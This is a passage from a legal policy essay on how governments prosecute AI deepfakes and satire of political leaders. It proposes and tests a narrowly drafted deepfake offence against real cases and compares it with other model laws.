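None of these accounts describes what Prabowo says or does in the video. If he announces a fake emergency, that would be a good reason to prosecute, but if he only dances, it would not. Knowing that the creator wanted followers doesn't help to distinguish the two cases, because forgers and comedians both want an audience.

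### Older jokes and edited text

Indonesian police were arresting people over memes long before AI made memes easy to create. In 2017 they arrested a woman, Dyann, for sharing a meme of Setya Novanto, the speaker of the House of Representatives, whose lawyers had filed a defamation case against her and others on 10 October. She said she had shared it for fun, and police held her only briefly (Global Voices' *Indonesian police go after social media users for mocking house speaker* (2017)).

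After the nationwide protests of August 2025, Amnesty International (2025) counted 959 people whom it considered arbitrarily arrested. It highlighted eight activists accused of inciting violence, who faced six to 12 years in prison. They had published, among other things, a legal aid hotline number for students and a screenshot of a news article edited as satire.

That description resembles the case of Khariq Anhar, a student at the University of Riau. In October 2026 a Jakarta court found him guilty of manipulating electronic information because he had posted altered text during the protests, and sentenced him to five months in prison, according to *Khariq Anhar Dihukum 5 Bulan Penjara Terkait Kasus Timpa Teks* (Simanjuntak, 2026). His is the only conviction among the Indonesian cases here. The case involved placing new text over existing text, which anyone can do with a phone, and no law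 aimed at AI would have changed his position. The conviction is not absurd, because an edited news report can deceive people, as the fake report about Catherine Connolly did. Whether the conviction was right depends on whether he meant readers to believe the altered version.

### India and Kenya

In January 2026 police in Muzaffarpur, in the Indian state of Bihar, arrested Pramod Kumar Raj over AI-generated videos and audio of the prime minister and the president. They seized his device and opened an investigation. According to the OECD's *Man Arrested in Bihar for Circulating AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of National Leaders*, the material was intended to mislead the public, undermine trust in constitutional offices and threaten social harmony.

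The first of those aims would justify a case if police could prove it. The second is almost word for word the definition of the old crime of seditious libel, and the third could describe any heated political argument. The summary doesn't include what the fake leaders said or what offence police charged. India's rules at the time already let an agency order a platform to remove the clips within 36 hours, so police did not need to arrest anyone to stop the clips from spreading.

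Kenya's worst cases did not lead to charges. In December 2024, several young men disappeared after posting pictures that mocked President William Ruto. Some of the pictures were AI images of him in a coffin, while the cartoonist Gideon Kibet, known as Kibet Bull, drew silhouettes. The police denied holding the men, who reappeared in early January 2025 after about two weeks.

A picture of a living president in a coffin is cruel, and a realistic one could start a false rumour that he had died. If the Kenyan government was worried about that rumour, it could have published a photograph of Ruto at work. No statute can protect people from abduction, since the abductors acted without one. But a law that made such pictures a crime would give the next abduction a legal excuse.

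### Which offences did the work

| Law used | Who | What they published | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating electronic information | AMA and JS, Indonesia | Fake government aid videos | Sent to prosecutors |
| Manipulation and indecency | SSS, Indonesia | Image of two presidents kissing | Four or five days in custody; charges not dropped |
| Manipulation | Khariq Anhar, Indonesia | Altered text | Five months in prison |
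| Manipulation and incitement | AYP and AF, Indonesia | Text post and comments | Arrested as suspects |
| Identity theft and misinformation | Man in Cimahi, Indonesia | AI video of Prabowo | Arrested |
| Defamation | Dyann, Indonesia | Meme of the House speaker | Brief detention |
| Not reported | Pramod Kumar Raj, India | AI video and audio of two leaders | Arrested; device seized |
| None | Several men, Kenya | Images mocking Ruto | Held for about two weeks by unknown men |

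None of these people is known to have been charged under a law written for deepfakes. That fits the idea that authorities mostly use general offences against people who mock leaders, but it is weak evidence because Indonesian police had no deepfake offence to use. A country with both kinds of law would be a better test, and South Korea comes closest. In the June 2026 elections, South Korean police investigated far more people over false claims and smears in general than over deepfakes, although many of the general cases probably had nothing to do with images.

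The clearest pattern is in the first four rows, where the same article was used against a satirist, a student who changed some text, two men who posted about a speech, and two people who took money from the poor. If a drafter asked whether the police needed that article, they could honestly say yes, citing the fraud victims, without mentioning the other cases.

### What the record leaves out

Nobody has a full count of arrests over AI images of presidents and ministers. Abbas and colleagues provide the widest survey of the laws. Of its 409 entries, 242 (59%) include a power to imprison, while only 107 include a power to require a correction. But the survey leaves out laws on obscenity, incitement and defamation unless they have specific provisions on false or harmful information. It also omits state and provincial laws, which matters in India. Many of the provisions that police use against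 satirists are therefore missing. The survey records satire defences only as free text, so it doesn't show how many laws have one.

Incident databases have a different bias. The OECD's entries on Cimahi and Bihar are AI-generated summaries of news articles, and news articles about an arrest mostly repeat what the police said. The Cimahi entry also includes the claim that "law enforcement and legal charges further confirm the harm has materialized", which would make the student's arrest evidence that her joke did harm. If a government cited the number of recorded incidents to justify a new law, it would partly be counting its own arrests as evidence of the problem.

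Reporters also cover arrests, but usually not the cases that police quietly drop a year later. Some suspects in the table may have gone free and others may be in prison. The missing outcomes could make states look harsher or more lenient toward satire than they are, and they mean the table can't support any claim about conviction rates. The table also omits people whom police questioned and released without telling the press.

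### The old offences have to change too

If Indonesia passed a well-drafted deepfake offence, limited to fakes that people believe and that were made to deceive them, it would not cover the student's image. Police could still arrest her for indecency and manipulation.

The principle that a specific law displaces a general one doesn't help satirists, because it applies only when both laws cover the same act. If the new offence is carefully defined to exclude a satirical image, the old offences still cover it. The principle would protect forgers, whose images fall under both the new and old offences, from a double charge.

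The drafter should therefore start with a clip that ought to be lawful, such as one showing the minister as a pig at a trough, and ask a prosecutor to name every existing offence that could be stretched to cover it. In Indonesia the list would include at least insult, indecency, manipulation, incitement, identity theft and false information. The new bill should then repeal or amend each of them, or state that nobody may be charged under them merely because a depiction of a person is false or disrespectful.

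Amending a law will often be better than repealing it. If Indonesia's manipulation article required an intent to make people believe that a depicted event happened, or to obtain money, either requirement would protect the student without affecting the case against the fraud suspects, who had both intents. Threats need an exemption from this requirement, so that a person who really plans to shoot a president can't use the fact that the threat was an edited picture as a defense.

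Lawmakers need to pay the same attention to who may file a complaint. Indonesia's new insult offence can be prosecuted only if the president personally complains, and its Constitutional Court stopped government bodies from filing defamation complaints. Neither limit helped AYP, because a stranger could report him for a different offence. Limits on who may start a case protect people only if they apply to the conduct itself, whichever offence the police say it is.

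Legislators will resist this, because a deepfake bill is popular and a bill that repeals six old offences takes much longer to argue for. Abbas and colleagues found that only 34 of the 409 instruments had been withdrawn, repealed or struck down, and a substantial share of those were pandemic emergency measures that expired. Courts can remove some offences, as Mongolia's Constitutional Court did in November 2025 when it invalidated the country's criminal offence of spreading false information. But the Indonesian example suggests that when offences are removed one at a time, the police mostly switch to another.

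### When the official makes the deepfake

In July 2025 Donald Trump posted an AI-generated video on Truth Social. According to Deccan Herald's *'No one is above the law'* (2025), it opens with Barack Obama, Joe Biden and other politicians talking about whether anyone is above the law. Trump and Obama then sit together in the White House until two FBI agents pin Obama down while Trump smiles. The video ends with Obama in a cell, wearing an orange prison uniform. Days earlier Trump's director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had accused senior Obama officials of a "treasonous conspiracy" and said Obama should stand trial.

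Trump would be guilty under Farizal's reading of the Indonesian manipulation article because he published a lifelike scene made from a real man's face. The Muzaffarpur police could also have treated the scene as a threat to social harmony.

Trump would probably be innocent under a test of deception. One user who replied asked whether Obama would be arrested, so that user must have known that he had not been. Another called the video comical. The video is ugly political speech with an obvious message, and an American who posted the same scene with the roles reversed should be just as safe. Equal application therefore means that an Indonesian student should have the same freedom as an American president, not that someone should prosecute Trump.

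A comedian who shows the FBI arresting a former president is obviously making it up. But a president supervises the FBI, so a slightly more sober version of the same clip on the president's account could pass for an announcement. If courts ask what a reasonable viewer would believe given where the clip appeared, an official can fail the test with a clip that a comedian could publish freely. That is a sensible result, and it doesn't require a special rule for officials.

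The scene may also frighten its target for a reason that no deepfake law addresses. Obama might reasonably have feared that the video showed a real plan, even though he did not have to fear that people would believe the footage was real. The remedy for such a plan is independent prosecutors and courts.

Enforcement is the harder problem. Federal prosecutors answer to the president, so they would be unlikely to charge him even over a real forgery, but nothing similar restrains them from charging people who mock him. If only the government's lawyers can prosecute an offence, the law will in practice be enforced only against the government's opponents. Canada's system, in which an independent commissioner investigates election offences, is better suited to a case against a minister. If the person depicted requests it, a court should also be able to order an office-holder to publish a correction,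 without waiting for a prosecutor.

Legislators can go further and require government accounts to label all realistic synthetic media. The objections to compulsory labels on satire are much weaker when the state is the speaker, because it has no need to leave its audience unsure what is real. Such a rule would not cover Trump's video, which he posted on his own account. Extending it to everything a sitting politician posts would cover such videos, but American judges would probably treat that as compelled speech, since presidents and senators are also candidates with opinions of their own.

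## A draft offence tested on real cases

The draft law below has six clauses. Clauses 1 and 2 deal with deception, clause 3 with sexual images, and the rest with proof, penalties and procedure. Its most debatable feature is that it leaves damage to reputation to civil law, for officials and everyone else.

### Deception

> **1.** A person commits an offence if they publish an image, video or sound recording and the prosecution proves that
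> (a) a reasonable person who came across it where the defendant published it, and considered it as a whole, would believe that the depicted event had happened;
> (b) the defendant knew that the event had not happened;
> (c) the defendant intended people to believe that it had happened, and intended that belief to cause a harm listed in clause 2; and
> (d) the harm followed, or would probably have followed soon if nobody had intervened.

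The clause does not mention AI, because a forger can splice a speech by hand. Paragraph (a) uses the reasonable-person definition recommended earlier to protect satire. *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations* (Zolynski, 2026) calls the EU's definition very comprehensive. That definition covers content that would falsely appear authentic "to a person", so, read literally, one gullible viewer is enough. This matters little in a labelling rule, but in a criminal offence it could mean a comedian is convicted. The objection to paragraph (a) is that people don't watch clips as a reasonable person would. They scroll past in seconds, while a judge sees the whole clip and already knows it is fake. Some clips that fool people will therefore fall outside the offence.

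Paragraph (b) makes the prosecution prove that the event never happened. Roth and Gotsis describe the "liar's dividend", Chesney and Citron's term for the advantage politicians gain when public awareness of deepfakes lets them dismiss genuine recordings as fake. If the accused had to prove that a recording was real, a minister could use the offence against whoever leaked it. The drawback is that a minister who really is a victim may have to give evidence and face questions about where he was at the time.

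Paragraphs (c) and (d) require a link between the lie and a harm. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that an intent to "deceive and manipulate" does not by itself remove First Amendment protection. An American defendant would challenge the words "would probably have followed soon", just as the court criticized California's "reasonably likely". But without those words, prosecutors in a case like the Biden robocall would have to find voters who believed the message. The challenge is less likely to succeed here than in California because the draft covers only a few harms, which are easier to check.

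> **2.** The harms are that
> (a) someone parts with money or property;
> (b) someone suffers physical injury;
> (c) voters are misled about how, when or whether they can take part in a public vote, what their vote will do, or who is standing; or
> (d) voters are misled about a candidate's record or support, if the publisher is that candidate or acts for them.

Paragraph (b) would cover a forged emergency broadcast that caused a stampede. It avoids terms such as "public order" and "social harmony", which police can apply to almost any political joke. Paragraph (c) covers party primaries as well as elections.

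The draft offence also protects jokes about voting, because clause 1 requires an intent to make people believe the clip. Canada's new offence of spreading false information about voting shows why that protection should be in the statute. According to the official summary, *Strong and Free Elections Act* (Government of Canada, 2026), the offence will not apply to parody or satire, but the section that creates it has no such exception.

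Paragraph (d) is the weakest part of the list. The US Supreme Court has protected a lie about military medals, which is very similar to a lie about one's own record. The paragraph also applies only to candidates and their staff. The California court treated different rules for different speakers as a reason for strict scrutiny, although that law was more lenient towards candidates who posted fakes of themselves. An American drafter may have to leave this paragraph out.

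### Sexual images

> **3.** (1) A person commits an offence if they publish, or threaten to publish, a realistic sexual image of an identifiable person, and know that the person shown has not consented or do not care whether they have.
> (2) A sexual image shows a sexual act, or a person's genitals, anus or female nipples.
> (3) An image is realistic if a reasonable person would take it for a real image of the person shown. Courts must ignore any label.
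> (4) The offence does not cover nudity without a sexual act if the accused published the image as comment on a matter of public concern. An image is not such comment merely because the person shown is famous or holds a particular job.
> (5) A threat counts whether or not the image exists.

This offence does not require deception or proof of harm, because the wrong is the lack of consent. Paragraph (2) would exclude the Indonesian student's image of two presidents kissing. Under paragraph (5), prosecutors pursuing a blackmailer like the one in Malaysia would not have to find a finished video.

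Victims' groups could fairly object that the clause does not cover making an image, which the law in New South Wales does cover. A woman who finds forged nudes of herself on a colleague's laptop would have no case until he published them or threatened to. Covering creation would help her, but it would also give police a reason to search the devices of people who had not shown anyone an image.

### Proof, equality and penalties

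> **4.** (1) The accused does not have to prove that a publication was satire, and a missing label is not evidence of deception.
> (2) A person's public office or fame does not create an additional offence, raise a penalty, remove a defence or give their complaint priority.

> **5.** (1) The normal penalty is a fine in proportion to the offender's income.
> (2) A court may instead impose up to two years in prison under clause 3, or under clause 1 if the offender meant to obtain money or cause injury.
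> (3) Police may not hold anyone before trial for an offence that carries only a fine.

Forgeries of leaders sometimes do more damage than other forgeries, and supporters of special protection would raise this against clause 4(2). The list of harms already allows for it, because a fake finance minister who persuades 10,000 people to hand over their savings causes more loss than a fake shopkeeper who fools ten.

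Clause 5 ties the fine to income because one sum cannot suit both a food courier and a campaign with millions to spend. An organisation's fine would have to depend on its turnover. The offence does not carry prison because police could then hold a government's critics during the campaign and drop the charges after the vote. Election officials might object that misleading people out of voting deserves prison as much as stealing money does, but a fine can still be severe, as the $6 million penalty for the Biden robocall was.

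### Procedure

> **6.** (1) Only these may start a case: the person in a sexual image or someone acting for them; a person who lost money or suffered injury; and, where voters are the victims, the independent electoral body.
> (2) A prosecutor who does not answer to anyone in the publication must consent in writing to each charge. Charges under clause 1 must come within a year of publication.
> (3) A judge must end the case at the accused's request if the prosecution's evidence, even if true, would not prove the offence. The state then pays the accused's legal costs.
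> (4) Nobody may face a charge under another law merely because a depiction is false or disrespectful.
> (5) The prosecutor must publish figures on enforcement every year.
> (6) Clauses 1 and 2 lapse after six years unless parliament renews them.

Under paragraph (1), a stranger could not report a student for mocking a president. The weak point is the electoral body, which the governing party controls in some countries. Voters should be able to ask a court to review the body's refusal to act.

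Paragraph (2) is hard to meet where every prosecutor works for a justice minister who works for the president. Such a country would need an outside lawyer with a fixed term to handle these cases, which would cost money and could lead to arguments over who appoints the lawyer.

The early dismissal rule adapts a civil procedure for lawsuits meant to silence critics, described in *Defining Defamation* (2017), a set of principles from the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19. The defendant first shows that the speech concerned a matter of public interest. Demands for documents then stop, and the claimant must show from the complaint alone, "with convincing clarity", that they would win. If the claimant fails, the court can award costs. That test is too strict for forgery, because evidence of intent is often on the forger's own phone. Paragraph (3) therefore lets the prosecution use whatever the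 investigation has found. Even so, a judge who ends a case early may free a forger whose messages would have come to light later.

Even with paragraph (4), the same bill should repeal the offences of insulting officials, the head of state and public institutions, and require intent to deceive for any broad offence of manipulating electronic information. Otherwise police could choose another charge, as they did in Indonesia.

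The annual figures should give the number of complaints, who made them and how many concerned officials, along with the charges, early dismissals, convictions and penalties. The best argument for collecting them comes from laws against incitement to hatred. OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) contains the Rabat Plan of Action, in which experts advised states on these laws. They found that real incitement often went unpunished while authorities used vague laws against minorities, and they recommended systematic data collection. A deepfake law could fail in the same way, leaving forgers unpunished while comedians are prosecuted, and a single total of convictions would not show this.

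Paragraph (6) gives parliament a reason to read those figures. Six years will usually cover at least one national election. Clause 3 is permanent because a lapse could leave voters unprotected if parliament is slow.

### Eight clips

Seven of the clips in the table are real or resemble real cases. The last is an invented example in which an official posts a lifelike video of himself rescuing a child from a fire.

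| Clip | Would a reasonable viewer believe it? | Intent and harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged sex video of a woman MP | Yes | No consent; nothing more needed | Offence, clause 3 |
| South Park's naked Donald Trump | No, as broadcast | Not reached | No offence |
| Biden robocall | Yes | Voters misled about the effect of voting | Offence, clause 1 |
| Kamala Harris parody advert | No, because of the script | No intent to deceive; no listed harm | No offence |
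| Ulsan candidate's fake news report about Time magazine | Yes | Candidate misled voters about his own support | Offence, clause 1 |
| Kerala's chief minister dancing | Perhaps | No listed harm | No offence |
| President Yoon's "confession", reposted as real without its title | Yes | Intent to deceive, but only his reputation suffers | No offence; civil claim |
| Official's fake rescue | Yes | Intent to deceive, but no listed harm unless he is a candidate | No offence |

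The Harris advert and the dance are easy cases under the draft, which is an improvement on some existing laws. Publishing either during an election in New South Wales could have been an offence under that state's law. The New South Wales law would probably not cover a confession spliced without AI. During an election, it would handle the fake rescue better than the draft, because the official's consent is no defence to its separate offence of publishing realistic AI material without a label.

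The forged sex video remains an offence even if the person who posts it adds a slogan about the MP's tax policy, because clause 3(4) never excuses depicting a sexual act. A forged nude with the same slogan is harder to prosecute, because the publisher would call it political comment and the prosecution would have to persuade the court that the slogan was a pretext. South Park's makers could show that the nakedness was itself the joke about a vain leader, but someone who just adds a slogan to a forged nude usually couldn't.

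Steve Kramer, who commissioned the Biden robocall, said he wanted to warn people about AI. That motive alone would not excuse him under clause 1, because he could want to warn people and still intend voters to believe that Biden was telling them to save their votes. Senator David Pocock also made deepfakes as a warning, but he told people they were fake. Kramer's arguments about the status of the primary and of Biden would also fail, because clause 2(c) covers any public vote, whoever's voice the caller used.

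The harm element is hard to apply to the Ulsan case. The candidate posted his video in February for an election in June and soon withdrew, so the video probably changed no votes. The draft covers him only because clause 2(d) counts misleading voters as harm. That harm is less tangible than losing money, and a court that wanted tangible harm might acquit him. The draft would also cover the local candidates who used an avatar of Yoon to fake his endorsement in 2022.

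### How other models differ

The *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications* from Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, also uses a reasonable-person test. It bans deceptive deepfakes of candidates and parties within 90 days of an election unless they carry a label. The candidate can ask a court to stop publication. Fines reach $1,000 in ordinary cases, $5,000 if the publisher meant to cause violence and $10,000 for repeat offenders. News reports that question a clip's authenticity are exempt, and so is satire, even without a label.

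The satire exemption is generous, but the rest of the text is broader than it seems. The publisher must have meant to injure a candidate's reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter", so intent to harm a candidate's reputation is enough, and most satirists have that intent. The model also covers people who "should have known" that a clip was deceptive. Beller (2025), in *AI Election Deepfakes*, a Public Citizen presentation on such bills, says that people who unknowingly repost are not liable, but under the model's wording someone who reposts a clip carelessly could be.

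It would also miss two of the clearest forgeries in the table. It covers only candidates and parties "on the state or local ballot", so Kramer could have repeated his argument about Biden. It would not cover the Ulsan video, which came out about a month before the 90-day period began.

Alabama's satire exemption is much narrower. According to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack, it covers satire that depends substantially on a person's own ability to impersonate a candidate, and "not upon technology or artificial intelligence". An impressionist could therefore tell a joke in Harris's voice that Christopher Kohls could not tell with AI, even if nobody believed either version.

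Two other proposals are closer to the draft. The States Project's *Ensure Voters Get Accurate Information* would ban knowingly false statements about the time, place or manner of an election, and digital content that impersonates official election messages. It would cover a forged leaflet, which clause 1 does not, so a country without a general law on false voting information should adopt such a rule as well. A proposal by the Australian scholar Ray, summarised by Roth and Gotsis, would punish people who publish altered images containing a materially misleading statement about electoral matters. Its defence for education, comedy or satire applies only if the publisher identified the image as altered, so a deadpan joke would still need a label.

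The draft departs from two publications by requiring no label. *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, argues that a narrow disclosure rule would stand a better chance in court than a ban. That is probably right for paid advertising. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) goes further. It examines how 11 organisations applied the voluntary framework of Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, and concludes that even artistic synthetic media should normally carry a disclosure, though one that preserves the work.

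As a label, the makers of the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* put halos above people whose faces they had altered to protect them. But the voice-cloning company Respeecher reported that creators worried labels could break the audience's immersion. A voluntary code can leave decisions about labelling to the artist, while a criminal court would have to decide whether a label like the halo was clear enough.

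ARTICLE 19's principles concern reputation only. The draft respects their call to abolish criminal defamation by leaving reputation off its list of harms. Clause 4(2) matches their rule that officials get no special protection in complaints, standards of liability or penalties. The principles also treat a statement as opinion when its audience obviously understands it as humorous or satirical. The draft differs most on prosecutors. Where criminal defamation still exists, ARTICLE 19 wants police and prosecutors to take no part in such cases, even if the target is a senior official. That makes sense for insults, but it would leave thousands of voters to bring their own case over a forged voting message, so the draft relies on an independent prosecutor instead.

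The Rabat Plan's test for criminal incitement has six parts: context, the speaker's standing, intent, content and form, the extent of the speech, and the likelihood and imminence of harm. Faith4Rights' *Threshold test* (2022), a one-page guide, explains that a statement must meet all six to be a crime. The draft uses context, intent and likelihood similarly. It does not require a large audience, because one forged nude sent to someone's employer can harm them. It also does not make the speaker's standing a general element, although a fake arrest can be more believable when it comes from a president's account than from a comedian's.

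The Rabat experts also separate speech that deserves a criminal penalty, speech that may justify a civil or administrative remedy, and speech that deserves neither. Of the cases in the table, the robocall belongs in the criminal group, the false confession in the civil group and the chief minister's dance in the group that deserves neither.

### What the draft gets wrong

**The confession.** The draft imposes no penalty on someone who strips the title from Yoon's false confession and passes it off as real, though that is a serious lie. A fake of a candidate taking a bribe, released the night before a vote, would also go unpunished. Adding serious harm to reputation to clause 2 would cover both, but it would also bring back criminal defamation, which the Inter-American Court rules out for statements of public interest about official conduct. Satirists would still have a defence in clause 1(a)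 and (c), but a president could have them investigated first. The less restrictive remedy is a civil court that can order a correction within 24 hours, though even that may come too late on the last night of a campaign.

**The private victim.** Leaving reputation out of the offence hurts ordinary people more than presidents. If someone forges a recording of a teacher using racist language, she may lose her job, and she has no press office to deny it. Roth and Gotsis note Ray's point that defamation cases take time and money. Legal aid for a quick correction would help her without restricting other people's speech, though the public would pay for it. A legislature that also wants a crime could limit it to forged scenes that damage someone's reputation and have no bearing on public affairs. Prosecutors would then decide what counts as public affairs, and they might include a teacher's words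 in class, which would leave her case outside the offence.

**An official's fake rescue.** An official who is not yet a candidate could post a deepfake of himself rescuing a child and face no penalty. Extending clause 2(d) to everyone in office would close that gap, but it would define an offence by a person's job and make prosecutors check officials' boasts. Labels on government accounts and court-ordered corrections are milder remedies, but neither will do much if he posts on a personal account and his supporters don't care whether the child existed.

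Clause 1 requires knowledge, so someone who strongly suspects that a voting message is fake and forwards it to 5,000 people does not commit the offence. Adding recklessness would catch them. ARTICLE 19 accepts recklessness in defamation cases, but the Rabat experts rejected it for incitement. In a family group chat, a single emoji may determine whether a suspicion counts as strong, and police would have to read the chat to find out.

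**Forged nudes with a political slogan.** Some people who forge nudes of women politicians will escape conviction under clause 3(4), because the prosecution can't disprove their claim of political comment. Deleting that clause would protect those women fully, but it would also criminalise photorealistic satire that shows a leader as the emperor with no clothes. A legislature that sees many forged nudes and little satire of this kind could reasonably delete it.
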